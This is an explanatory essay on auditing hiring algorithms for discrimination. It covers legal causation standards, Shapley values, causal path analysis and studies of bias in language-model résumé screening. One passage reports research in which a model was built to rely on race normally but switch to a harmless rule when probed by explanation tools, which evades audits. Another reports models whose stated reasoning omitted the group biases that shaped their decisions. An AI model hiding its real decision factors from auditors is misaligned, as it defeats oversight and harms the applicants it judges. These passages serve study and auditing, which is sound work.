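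An auditor should not rely on a standard's name to identify it. When a US prosecutor removes a potential juror partly because of race, most state courts apply the "any motive" standard and most federal courts apply but-for. The federal appeals court for the western states asks whether race motivated the removal in "substantial part". Verstein found that judges applying this test compare the motives and go by the stronger one, so it is a primary-motive standard, even though "substantial part" sounds like a minimum amount.

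### What "motivating factor" means

According to Verstein, almost ten thousand federal opinions use Title VII's term "motivating factor", but none defines it clearly and authoritatively. He concludes that it means any motive.

His main argument is that "motivating factor" should not require a minimum strength. Suppose a boss has almost decided to fire someone for dangerous work, and a slight hostility to the employee's national origin settles the decision. That hostility is a but-for cause, even though it is tiny. If "motivating factor" excluded tiny motives, the employee would fail the easier motivating-factor test but pass the harder but-for test. The same could happen under a scoring rule if an applicant had 9.8 points for lawful reasons and 0.2 for group membership, and the 0.2 changed the outcome.

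Another reading would require the unlawful motive to be either a but-for cause or strong enough to produce the decision alone. Verstein rejects this because he found no employment case in which a court applied it. Once a plaintiff proved an unlawful motive, the employer won only when the court used the but-for, primary or sole standard. On Verstein's reading, all four applicants have a claim if the marker counts as a motive.

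In practice, plaintiffs have gained little from this test. Sullivan, in *Making Too Much of Too Little?*, agrees that in theory even a "smidgeon" of bias is enough. He suggests that judges find the idea unfamiliar and resist it, often by dismissing biased comments as "stray remarks". The same-decision defence already makes plaintiffs' lawyers wary of the test. It can also put them in conflict with their clients, because a lawyer can still collect fees when the client gets no damages.

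In 2006, the law professor Martin Katz named this weak kind of influence *minimal causation*, meaning some causal force that is neither necessary nor sufficient for the decision. The marker had that role for Q, R and S. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Katz called minimal causation the best definition of "motivating factor".

In *A Rosetta Stone for Causation* (2018), Katz welcomes Verstein's model but thinks it needs a better justification for putting numbers on motives. Katz argues that lawyers already assume motives have amounts when they call a motive sufficient or necessary. A motive is sufficient if it is strong enough by itself to make the person act, and necessary if the other motives are too weak without it. Neither idea makes much sense unless motives can be added together. In *Who Cares About the Cult of Ptolemy?* (2018), Verstein replies that readers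 may treat the numbers as a metaphor. The numbers in a scoring rule need no such defence, because they are the actual inputs to the decision.

Katz also wanted to include cases in which an unlawful motive was present but the person who had it did not act. An applicant with the marker and no other points against them scores 4 and passes, but the model has still penalised them for group membership. Such people rarely sue, and Katz does not argue that they should win, but an auditor with access to the model can count them.

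### Bavli's middle test

Bavli thinks both legal tests are inadequate. The but-for test lets a discriminating employer escape liability whenever there was a good enough lawful reason, and employers can often invent one afterwards. He considers the motivating-factor test too vague to be a test of causation.

Bavli illustrates the vagueness with a racist employer who rejects a Black applicant for a delivery job. The applicant has no driving licence, so nobody could have hired him, and it is unclear whether race played a part. If race counts only when the employer consciously considers it, a committed racist who rejects Black applicants without thinking about race would escape liability. A recruiter who recalls a stereotype and pushes it out of mind might still be liable. Bavli concludes that jurors have to rely on intuition and that different juries will reach different answers.

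His alternative is the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for tort law. A factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. Write v(S) = 1 if the factors in set S would lead to rejection by themselves, and v(S) = 0 if not. The marker then passes if the applicant's file contains some set S, including the marker, for which

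v(S) = 1 and v(S without the marker) = 0

For R, the relevant set is the marker and the failed test. Together they score 11, which is enough for rejection, but the test alone scores 7, which is not. R's missing licence does not matter, because an auditor needs to find only one such set.

| Applicant | Set containing the marker | Score with marker | Score without | NESS cause? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
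| P | Marker, failed test | 11 | 7 | Yes |
| Q | Marker, failed test | 11 | 7 | Yes |
| R | Marker, failed test | 11 | 7 | Yes |
| S | Marker, missing licence | 16 | 12 | No |

The only other set for S that contains the marker is the marker alone, which scores 4 and is not sufficient. So the marker fails the NESS test for S, even though it added the same 4 points.

In *Causation in Civil Rights Legislation* (2021), Bavli states the test in words a court could use. A protected characteristic is a cause if it was a but-for cause, or would have been one without some other factor or combination of factors. Brian Clarke had earlier proposed that the characteristic must be necessary to the set of facts that "led to" the decision. Bavli points out that this is the but-for test again, because if the set has to include all of R's problems, the marker is no longer necessary to it.

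Bavli would let plaintiffs who pass the NESS test seek full remedies, and would have courts analyse damages separately to prevent windfalls. He argues that courts could adopt the test under the current statutes, but he also drafts amendments because the Supreme Court has favoured but-for causation. A leading restatement of American tort law already uses a simple version of the test for cases like the two fires. In discrimination law, an auditor should present a NESS result as additional information, not as proof that a legal standard is met.

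The NESS test becomes much easier to pass when candidates compete for one job. Bavli applies it to the example from *Babb v. Wilkie*, in which an employer takes 5 points off an older candidate who was already 5 points behind. He removes the lawful factor by imagining that the candidates were otherwise tied. The age penalty then decides the promotion, so age is a NESS cause. But any penalty, even a hundredth of a point, would decide between tied candidates. In a ranking system, this version of the test is therefore very close to the "any motive" standard.

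### Splitting one reason into two

The result for S depends on treating the missing licence as a single factor. Suppose the employer replaced the licence requirement with two requirements, a licence and a safety certificate, and assigned 6 points for lacking each. If S lacked both, the total would still be 16. But the marker would now pass the NESS test, because the marker and one missing document add up to 10, while one missing document alone scores 6.

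This version resembles another example that Bavli discusses, in which three fires burn and any two would destroy the lodge. All three fires are NESS causes.

Lawyers disagree about whether to split a cause that is not already divided. If someone throws a lit match into a fire that is about to burn down a house, one could argue that the match was a cause because it could have combined with a part of the fire just too small to destroy the house alone. Verstein notes that the tort restatement takes no position on this argument, though Wright supports it. If courts accepted it for motives, half of S's licence penalty could combine with the marker, and the NESS test would give the same results as "any motive".

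An auditor can see how that argument affects large models without settling it. Suppose a rule adds points for many small items, none worth more than the marker's 4. If we add a rejected applicant's lawful items one at a time, the total cannot jump from below 6 to 10 or more in one step, so at some point it will be at least 6 and below 10. Adding the marker at that point reaches the threshold. Under such a rule, the marker is therefore a NESS cause of every rejection of an applicant who has it.

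Only an item worth more than the marker can cross that gap, as S's missing licence does. An auditor should therefore list the factors before running the test, normally using the fields that the software handles separately. Otherwise, the auditor could change the finding by grouping the same fields differently.

### Averaging over every order

The NESS test gives only a yes or no. Bavli also describes a way to measure a cause's effect by averaging, again using the two fires. The outcome is 1 if the lodge burns and 0 if it does not. With Fire A, the lodge burns whether or not Fire B is present, so the average is 1. Without Fire A, the lodge burns only if Fire B is present, so the average is 0.5. Fire A's effect is the difference, 0.5. Bavli notes that this method essentially agrees with the NESS test when a factor can push the outcome in only one direction.

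With just two factors, his average equals the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players. To calculate it for a rejection, an auditor starts with no points, adds the applicant's factors one at a time, and records which factor takes the score to 10 or more. The auditor repeats this for every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is the share of orders in which it triggers the rejection.

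R has three factors, so there are six orders:

| Order of adding R's factors | Running score | Factor that triggers rejection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marker, test, licence | 4, 11, 23 | Test |
| Marker, licence, test | 4, 16, 23 | Licence |
| Test, marker, licence | 7, 11, 23 | Marker |
| Test, licence, marker | 7, 19, 23 | Licence |
| Licence, marker, test | 12, 16, 23 | Licence |
| Licence, test, marker | 12, 19, 23 | Licence |

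The marker triggers one rejection in six, the failed test another and the missing licence the other four. The same calculation for all four applicants gives:

| Applicant | Marker's value for the decision | Other factors' values | Marker's value for the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1/2 | Test 1/2 | 4 points |
| Q | 1/6 | Test 2/3, postcode 1/6 | 4 points |
| R | 1/6 | Test 1/6, licence 2/3 | 4 points |
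| S | 0 | Licence 1 | 4 points |

The last column is constant because the marker adds 4 points whenever it enters. If an auditor reports a Shapley value without saying whether it explains the score or the decision, S's marker could appear to be a 4-point penalty or irrelevant.

A value of 1/6 does not mean that there is a one-in-six chance that R was discriminated against, or that a court should award a sixth of the damages. It also does not show how close the decision was. Q and R have the same value, although without the marker Q would be 1 point from passing and R would be 10. The value also falls when there are more lawful objections. If P had also lacked a licence, the marker's value would have dropped from 1/2 to 1/6, even though the model would have treated group membership the same way.

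For a rule like this one, a positive Shapley value for the decision means exactly the same as passing the NESS test. The general formula shows why. For a file with *n* factors, the value of factor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other factors, and |S| is the number of factors in the set. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those factors come before *i*, so it is always positive. The second bracket is 1 if adding *i* turns an acceptance into a rejection and 0 if it changes nothing. It is never negative, because factors only add points. The total is therefore positive if adding *i* turns an acceptance into a rejection for at least one set, which is the NESS condition.

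This stops being true when a factor can help as well as hurt. For example, a model might reject women, but not men, for a failed test alone, reject men, but not women, for a career gap alone, and reject anyone with both. Suppose a woman with both applies. In one of the six orders in which her sex, failed test and career gap can be added, her sex follows only the failed test and changes acceptance to rejection. In another, it follows only the career gap and changes rejection to acceptance. It has no effect in the other four, so its Shapley value is zero. Sex still passes the NESS test, because being a woman with a failed test is enough for rejection, and a failed test alone is not. An auditor should look at the separate contributions before treating a zero as evidence that sex did not matter.

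### Measuring influence in real models

Datta, Sen and Zick brought this kind of averaging into the auditing of automated decisions in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016). Their example was a moving company whose hiring software receives each applicant's sex and ability to lift heavy weights. Men in the data can lift more on average, so both inputs are correlated with being hired, whichever one the software uses.

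To tell these cases apart, the auditor replaces one input with a value drawn at random from the population and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. The input's influence is the proportion of draws that change the decision. If one applicant in five has the group marker, a random draw removes P's marker four times out of five, and P passes each time it is removed. The marker's influence on P's rejection is therefore 0.8. Its influence on R's rejection is zero, because R fails with or without the marker.

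Datta, Sen and Zick also replaced several inputs together to catch cases like R's. They used Shapley values to calculate how much each input added to the influence of the others.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method that applies Shapley values to a model's prediction, usually a score. SHAP measures each input against an average over a reference group instead of against zero. If one applicant in five has the marker, its average contribution is 0.8 points, so P's marker gets a value of 3.2 instead of 4. Changing the reference group would change that number even if the scoring rule stayed the same.

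Some versions of SHAP also fill in missing inputs with values typical for the rest of the file, which can give credit to an input the model never uses. In the moving company's case, sex could receive a positive value just because it helps predict lifting ability. An auditor investigating whether the model uses sex should choose the version that breaks the link between inputs, as Datta, Sen and Zick's method does.

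A dishonest vendor could also fool the software, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed. Explanation tools submit many artificial files to the model, some of which look unlike any real person's. The researchers built a model that relied on race for realistic files but switched to a harmless rule when a file looked artificial. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless factor. Auditors can reduce this risk by testing real files with small, plausible changes.

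### Motive without a mind

All these methods measure how an input affects an output, but they don't establish whether that input is a *motive*. Verstein defines a motive as a reason that a person takes to be guiding, which excludes unconscious bias. He thinks the law generally counts only conscious motives. In *Price Waterhouse*, four justices explained that sex was a motive if an employer truthfully giving its reasons at the moment of decision would have included that the candidate was a woman.

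A scoring formula has no reasons in this sense. The people who chose its inputs do, but they may not have known how a trained model would use those inputs. An auditor can show that the marker entered the calculation and added 4 points, but would need a further argument to call that a motive.

The strength of that argument depends on why motives matter. If Katz is right that the law treats motives as causes, it is easy to treat the marker the same way, since it contributes to a total that triggers a decision. Verstein suggests in his reply to Katz that the law might sometimes care about motives because they reveal bad character. On that view, a formula's weights are relevant only as evidence about the people who designed or kept it. The NESS test avoids the problem because an auditor can apply it without making any claim about a mind.

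In an audit report, "the model used group membership and this added 4 points" is safer than "the model was motivated by group membership" because the auditor can demonstrate the first statement.

### How much weight is enough

Under the "any motive" standard, any weight above zero counts as discrimination. Trained models rarely give an input a weight of exactly zero, so this is a demanding rule. With enough data, an auditor could find some effect of sex or race in almost any model that takes them as inputs.

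Small weights can affect many people. Suppose a vendor's model screens a million members of a protected group, and 5 percent of them score between 10 and 11. If their scores are spread evenly over that range, a penalty of just 0.01 points would account for about 500 rejections. Each of those 500 people could say the marker was a but-for cause of their rejection.

This is why Verstein's objection to a minimum strength matters in practice. An auditor should not apply any minimum to an applicant whose decision the marker changed. A minimum makes more sense for people like Q, R and S, whom the model would have rejected anyway.

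The law could supply a minimum for those cases. California requires a *substantial* motivating factor, and British courts require an influence that is more than trivial. Katz suggests in his Jotwell review that "substantial" might mean only "more than trivial". But neither phrase translates into a number of points. In *Price Waterhouse*, Justice O'Connor thought "substantial" was more demanding than "motivating", while Katz has argued that it logically cannot be.

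Measurement error sets a different kind of minimum, the smallest effect the audit can detect. If two training runs on the same data give the marker weights of 0.03 and −0.02, the auditor has no good evidence that the model disadvantages the group. A more precise audit might lower this minimum. An auditor should not describe an effect as legally trivial just because it was too small to measure.

The auditor could also ask whether the marker can ever tip an applicant into rejection. If no realistic combination of lawful factors puts an applicant close enough to the threshold for the marker to change the outcome, the marker affects scores but never decisions. The marker can change the outcome in the invented rule, which rejects anyone who has both the marker and a failed test. This approach connects the minimum to consequences for applicants, but the auditor has to know which files are realistic.

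The report should also give the measured weight, whichever minimum the auditor uses, so that readers can apply a different one.

### Reasons that language models give

An auditor can ask a language model the question that the justices imagined asking an employer. Many models write out their reasoning before a decision, and the auditor can search that text for mentions of race or sex. The search is easy, but it can miss motives because the text does not reliably include everything that influenced the decision.

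*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on hiring tasks. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. The models also inferred group membership from subtle clues such as college affiliations, and their written reasoning showed no sign of the resulting bias.

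In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for such hidden influences automatically. They tested six models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model suggested features that might matter and wrote versions of each application with and without them. The method flagged a feature if it significantly changed the decisions but the models did not cite it as a reason. The flagged features included race and gender, as well as less familiar ones such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing.

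These experiments are good evidence that race or sex can influence a model's answer even when the model does not mention it. They are weaker evidence about how often newer models leave out such influences, because companies have since replaced many of the models tested. They also do not show that the models were concealing anything, since a model may have no accurate record of what affected its answer.

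Even an accurate explanation could leave the attribute out. If a model rejected R and explained that R had failed the test and had no licence, both reasons would be true, and the missing licence would justify the result, alone or together with the failed test. For P, the same kind of explanation would be seriously misleading, because the failed test was not enough on its own. An auditor reading only the explanations could not tell these cases apart.

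A mention of race is not conclusive either. The model's output might mention an applicant's race only in a statement that it will be ignored, or it might include a reason that had no effect on the decision. The auditor can test a stated reason by changing that feature in the file and running the model again. When several reasons were each enough for a rejection, as with R, the auditor also has to remove some of the lawful ones before changing race can affect the decision.

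## Separating permitted from forbidden causal routes

Applicant Q loses 4 points for the marker and 3 for the flagged postcode, and both penalties trace back to group membership. The employer may have no excuse for the first penalty but a plausible one for the second, for example if shifts end late and the flagged area has no night buses. An auditor who forbids the first route and permits the second needs a way to let group membership affect the score through one route but not the other.

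### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) separates permitted from forbidden causal routes by supposing that the model treats an applicant as a member of one group, while the applicant has the postcode they would have had as a member of the other.

Write Y(a, M(b)) for the decision when the model reads group *a* and the postcode is the one the applicant would have had in group *b*. Let 1 mean rejection and 0 acceptance. Moving from the other group (0) to the protected group (1), the three effects are:

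total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The auditor measures the total effect by changing both the group information the model reads and the postcode. Changing only the group information gives the direct effect, and changing only the postcode gives the indirect effect. For a whole population, the auditor averages each difference in the model's output.

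Pearl describes the average direct and indirect effects for hiring, with men as the starting group and qualifications as the mediator. The direct effect is how much male hiring would change if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect is how much it would change if men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men.

These natural effects differ from a *controlled* direct effect, in which the auditor assigns everyone the same postcode. The finding can then depend on which postcode the auditor picks. With an unflagged postcode, the marker raises Q's score from 7 to 11 and causes a rejection. With a flagged one, it raises the score from 10 to 14, but Q is rejected either way. A natural effect uses the postcode the applicant would have had in the starting group, so the auditor doesn't pick it.

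### The sentence from *Carson*

Pearl took his account of direct discrimination from a federal appeals court ruling, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (7th Cir. 1996). The court wrote that the central question in any employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had remained the same". Pearl calls his condition for a natural direct effect a literal translation of that test. For Q, the test is the all-else-equal comparison, which leaves 10 points and a rejection.

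The case is a weak basis for a general theory. Cathy Carson was a white employee whose white supervisor fired her during her probation and replaced her with another white person. The trial judge thought the replacement's race ruled out her claim. The appeals court disagreed, and wrote the sentence to explain why a replacement's race does not settle the matter. Carson lost anyway, because her main argument was that a Black colleague deserved dismissal more than she did. Nobody in the case claimed race had affected her qualifications, so the judges had no reason to choose between a direct and a total effect.

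Lily Hu observes in *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), an essay in the online magazine Phenomenal World, that legal scholars do not regard *Carson* as a major decision. Pearl also writes that defendants must prove that race and sex had no direct influence on hiring, although plaintiffs normally bear the burden of proof. His formulas do not depend on either point. They define a direct effect precisely, and an auditor can use that definition without accepting that only direct effects matter legally.

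### Why Q's two routes do not add up

For Q, the direct and indirect effects do not sum to the total effect, and they change with the starting point.

| Starting point | Change the marker only | Change the postcode only | Change both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q's own file: 14 points, rejected | 10 points, rejected: effect 0 | 11 points, rejected: effect 0 | 7 points, accepted: effect −1 |
| Q as a member of the other group: 7 points, accepted | 11 points, rejected: effect +1 | 10 points, rejected: effect +1 | 14 points, rejected: effect +1 |

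If we start from Q's own file, we reverse the rejection only by changing both routes. If we start from the other group, changing either route alone causes a rejection, so each route has an effect of 1 and the two effects sum to 2, although the total effect is only 1.

The two penalties add up to 7 points in both directions, but because the decision uses a threshold, whether either penalty changes the outcome depends on what is already in the file.

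Pearl proved a general rule that the total effect of a move equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse move. Going from the other group to the protected group, Q's direct effect is 1. The indirect effect of going back is 0, because Q at an unflagged postcode still has 11 points with the marker. The total is therefore 1 − 0 = 1. When all influences add, as in the score, reversing the move only flips the sign of the indirect effect, so the total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

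Many later papers avoid the mismatch by defining the indirect effect as whatever remains after the direct effect:

indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The parts now always sum to the total, but only because the auditor changes the marker first and the postcode second. For Q, starting from the other group, this order attributes the whole effect to the marker and none to the postcode. Changing the postcode first would attribute the whole effect to the postcode instead. Averaging the two orders, as Shapley values do, attributes half to each route.

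Two auditors could therefore run the same model on Q's file, report a "natural indirect effect" of 0 and of 1, and both be correct. A report has to state the starting group and the formula. For a complaint about one rejection, the applicant's own file is the better starting point because that decision is in dispute. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) likewise defines path-specific fairness from the person's actual group. But an auditor who reported only Q's two zeros would hide that group membership decided the case, so the report should also include the effect of changing both routes together.

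### From total effects to forbidden routes

The first influential causal definition of fairness in machine learning did not separate routes. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor fair to a person if its output would have had the same distribution had that person belonged to another group. For someone with group *a* and other features *x*, and for every other group *a′*, the condition is:

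P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

Here Ŷ is the prediction, and changing the group also changes everything the group affects. Q's rejection fails this test because Q would have had 7 points in the other group.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer who charges more for red cars would overcharge that group, even without recording race. In a simple linear version of the example, the insurer can fix this by adding race to the model. Race then accounts for the part of the colour preference unrelated to driving, leaving a measure of aggression. Removing race from the model would bring back the overcharge.

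The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only inputs that the protected attribute does not affect, but this excludes many inputs. If sex affects which department a student applies to, a university that considers applications department by department does not satisfy the definition, even if each department treats men and women alike.

In *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect along forbidden routes only. Their example is a physical fitness test, which affects men's and women's chances differently. An employer may have good reason to test construction workers but has none to test accountants, so the same route from sex through the test to the hiring decision is permitted for one job and forbidden for the other. Their method limits the size of the forbidden effect, then looks for the model closest to the original data within those limits.

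Their method averages over every variable on a forbidden route, which discards useful information about the individual. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018; final version Chiappa, 2019) corrects those variables instead. Suppose worse schools lower a group's test scores by 6 marks, and the auditor forbids that route. The model would then receive 60 for an applicant from the group who scored 54, and 76 for one who scored 70. The correction removes the group's disadvantage but keeps the difference between the two applicants. A decision is fair on this definition if it matches the one the person would have received had their group been different along the forbidden routes alone.

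Forbidding every route brings back the definition of Kusner and colleagues. Forbidding only the direct one gives Pearl's reading of *Carson*.

### The standard fairness model

Drawing every arrow between every field in an application is unrealistic for most audits. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore propose a *standard fairness model* that sorts the variables into four groups:

- **X** is the protected attribute.
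- **Z** holds background variables that X does not affect but that may differ between groups, such as age.
- **W** holds the mediators, such as education or postcode.
- **Y** is the outcome.

The auditor does not have to say how the mediators affect one another, and X and Z may share unknown causes. But the auditor must correctly decide which variables belong in Z and which in W.

This structure is enough for an auditor to split the observed gap between two groups into a direct effect, an indirect effect through W, and a spurious part that arises because the groups differ in Z. For example, if one group is younger on average and the model rejects young applicants more often, some of the gap is due to age. Plečko and Bareinboim turn these steps into a procedure called the Fairness Cookbook and provide software for it.

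A small invented example shows the arithmetic, leaving out Z. Suppose 60 percent of the protected group and 20 percent of everyone else live at flagged postcodes, and a model rejects applicants at these rates:

| | Flagged postcode | Unflagged postcode | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected group | 50% | 40% | 46% |
| Everyone else | 30% | 20% | 22% |

The gap is 24 points. For the direct effect, the auditor applies the protected group's rejection rates to everyone else's postcodes, which gives 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 40 = 42 percent. That is 20 points above the 22 percent that everyone else faces. For the indirect effect, the auditor applies everyone else's rejection rates to the protected group's postcodes and gets 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26 percent, which is 4 points above. The parts sum to 24 here because a flagged postcode adds 10 points to the rejection rate in both groups. In general,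 the direct effect is

Σ [E(Y | 1, m) − E(Y | 0, m)] × P(m | 0)

where the sum runs over the possible values *m* of the mediator. If there are background variables, the auditor does the calculation separately for each combination of them and averages the results.

The four-part model is too coarse when only some mediators are permitted. Plečko and Bareinboim discuss the courts of Broward County, Florida, which used software to predict reoffending from race, sex, age, juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. If a court accepts only some of these variables as legitimate grounds, the auditor can't rely on a single indirect effect and has to divide the mediators, W, into permitted and forbidden ones.

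### Testing résumé screeners with PopResume

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) divides W for AI systems that score résumés. Real résumés rarely state an applicant's race or sex, so researchers usually insert names into existing résumés to signal them. But this breaks the links between group, education and work history that produce indirect effects.

Yu and colleagues instead generated 60,884 résumés from US population data for five occupations: nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They sampled people aged 18 to 44 from a national census survey, which supplied sex, race, age, state and education. A second survey supplied realistic years of experience. First names came from birth records for the person's sex and age, and surnames from census figures for the person's race. Fixed rules then turned each profile into a résumé.

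Four language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite) scored the résumés as text. Four vision-language models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and, again, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite) scored them as page images, with and without a computer-generated photo of the applicant. Each score ran from 0 to 100. Five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes and four models per format make 120 tests.

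The researchers treated education and experience as the permitted route and name and state as the forbidden one. Write V(d, n, q) for the average score when the direct route, the name and state, and the qualifications are each set to those of a man (M) or a woman (W). The three effects of being a man are then:

direct = V(M, W, W) − V(W, W, W)

name and state = ½[V(M, M, M) − V(M, W, M)] + ½[V(M, M, W) − V(M, W, W)]

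qualifications = ½[V(M, M, M) − V(M, M, W)] + ½[V(M, W, M) − V(M, W, W)]

The weights of one half average over the two orders in which an auditor could change names and qualifications. The auditor always starts from women and changes the direct route first. The three parts sum to the total.

Most of these combinations never occur in a real person, so Yu and colleagues estimated them. They trained one set of statistical models to predict scores and another to predict the protected attribute, then combined the two so that errors in one matter less when the other is accurate. They counted an effect as present if its 95 percent interval excluded zero.

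They describe five patterns, which can overlap. In the table, positive numbers favour men or white applicants.

| Pattern | Tests | Example | Total | Direct | Name and state | Qualifications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effect, though the résumé states no sex or race | 49 of 80 | Llama, nurses, sex | +0.48 | +1.48 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel | 6 of 120 | Mistral, construction, sex | +0.24 | −2.43 | +2.43 | +0.24 |
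| Qualifications only | 6 of 120 | Llama, teachers, sex | +0.98 | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.83 |
| Name and state only | 6 of 120 | Gemini, software, race | −0.77 | −0.06 | −0.75 | +0.05 |
| Both name and state and qualifications | 53 of 120 | Llama, software, sex | +1.19 | −0.11 | −1.46 | +2.76 |

An audit that compares only average scores can miss opposing effects along different causal routes. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for software developers differed by only 0.03 points between men and women. According to the estimates, qualifications favoured men by 1.63 points, while names and states favoured women by 0.78 and the direct route favoured women by a further 0.88.

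Photos increased the direct effect noticeably in 8 of 20 comparisons. The largest change was for construction labourers, where InternVL2-8B favoured men by 0.07 points without photos and by 7.16 with them. The generated faces may also have differed in hairstyle or glasses, but it is hard to attribute a gap that large to those differences.

The most common single-route finding was a direct effect, which appeared in 49 of the 80 tests without photos. It is also the hardest to accept, because a model that reads only a résumé can respond to the applicant's sex only through something on the page. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer sex from details such as names and then use it, but by their own definitions, an effect that passes through the name belongs to the name route. If the analysis had included everything on the page in full detail, the direct effect would have been zero.

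A more likely source is the way they simplified the data. To keep the estimates stable, they sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, grouped the 50 states into four regions, and reduced seven levels of education to three, but the models received the actual names. The few men in the female-typical category probably have more ambiguous names than the women in it, and a model's response to that difference would appear in the results as a direct effect of sex.

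This also casts doubt on the cancellations. In the Mistral example, the direct effect is −2.43 and the name effect is +2.43. A method that had trouble telling sex apart from sex-typical names would be expected to produce opposite errors of the same size. The total is more trustworthy than the split. The finding about photos is too, because a photo is a new signal that the name route does not include. In 102 of the 120 tests, the total was below one point out of 100, which would change a decision only for applicants very close to a cut-off.

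Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked whether their method recovers a known bias, and propose planting one to test this. A simpler check would be to swap the names on otherwise identical résumés and score them again. This measures the effect of the name on the score directly, without a statistical model.

### What the estimates assume

An auditor who can run the model needs fewer assumptions than a researcher who has only records of past decisions. Both must estimate what the facts of Q's life would have been in the other group, but the researcher must also estimate how the model behaves.

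Separating permitted from forbidden routes requires a correct causal graph. To test the effect of errors in the graph, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, simulated 10,000 loan applicants and added a direct penalty for women. They then measured the share of applicants whose decision changed when their sex changed along forbidden routes only. The share was 43.0 percent with the correct graph, 1.2 percent when they left out the arrow from sex to the decision, and 44.5 percent when they added an arrow that should not have been there. Because the applicants were simulated, these figures are weak evidence about real lenders. But an analyst who assumes that a route does not exist will not look for an effect along it, while an unnecessary arrow can turn out to have no effect, so an auditor who is unsure whether an arrow belongs in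 the graph should include it.

Hidden common causes are a harder problem. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* gives an invented example in which an employer hires 6 percent of men with a criminal conviction and 20 percent of men without one. For women, the rates are 1 percent and 5 percent. Convictions hurt both sexes, but 99 percent of the men in the data have one and only 1 percent of the women do, so the overall hiring rates are 6.0 percent with a conviction and 5.2 percent without. An auditor whose data did not record sex would conclude that convictions made almost no difference. If convictions were assigned at random, the rates would be 3.5 percent and 12.5 percent.

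Postcode and test results could share a hidden cause in the same way, such as family wealth. Chiappa and Gillam note that when such a cause is missing from the data, an auditor cannot calculate the effect from the observed records without further assumptions. The auditor can still ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the finding. Kareem and Çeliktaş added hypothetical hidden causes of increasing strength, and even with the strongest, the lower estimate of the forbidden effect was about 21 percent.

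The effect along some routes cannot be measured even when there are no hidden causes. Suppose a person's postcode affects the hiring score both through the school they attend and in other ways, and the auditor permits only the effect through school. The auditor then needs two postcodes for the same person, one to determine the school and another to compute the score. No data set records where the same person would have lived as a member of each group. Pearl showed that experiments and unlimited records do not solve this in general. The auditor has to permit or forbid both effects of the postcode together, or add assumptions about individuals that nobody can test.

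The last requirement is overlap, meaning that both groups must include people with the same value of the mediator. The formula for the direct effect compares these people, and if there are none, the software extrapolates. PopResume comes close to this problem with names, because very few men have female-typical names. Its confidence intervals account for the limited number of résumés, but not for the error from extrapolating to people who are barely in the data. An auditor can avoid extrapolating by running the model on edited files, but these may be unlike any files the model will ever receive.

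### Who decides that a route is permitted

None of these methods can determine whether a route is permitted or forbidden. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) lets the user decide whether each effect counts as a business necessity, meaning that the employer or lender has a legitimate need for it. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) also lets the user choose which causal effects to remove, and its method removes the selected effects from a language model's output.

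Education is the usual candidate for a permitted route, and PopResume treats it as one. But a school system that underfunds schools in Black neighbourhoods affects who earns a degree, and employers who once refused to hire women affect who has ten years' experience. A model that rewards degrees and experience will pass the effects of that discrimination on to current applicants.

Plečko and Bareinboim note that, at Berkeley, society may be to blame for steering women away from some departments even if the university did not discriminate. Kusner and colleagues are much stricter. If discrimination makes members of a racial group more likely to default on loans, they would not let a lender use even a perfectly accurate forecast of default, because race is one of the causes of default. Chiappa and Gillam's correction allows a position between these two, in which the employer may consider education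 after the auditor has removed the part due to worse schools. This is attractive in principle, but it requires estimating how much each applicant's education suffered because of worse schools, and the employer still needs someone who can do the job today.

Which routes to permit depends partly on whom the audit is about. If it examines how one employer treated applicants, it makes sense to permit routes through qualifications that the job really requires. But if a public agency wants to know whether its decisions deepen existing inequality, permitting the route through education would leave out much of the effect it wants to measure.

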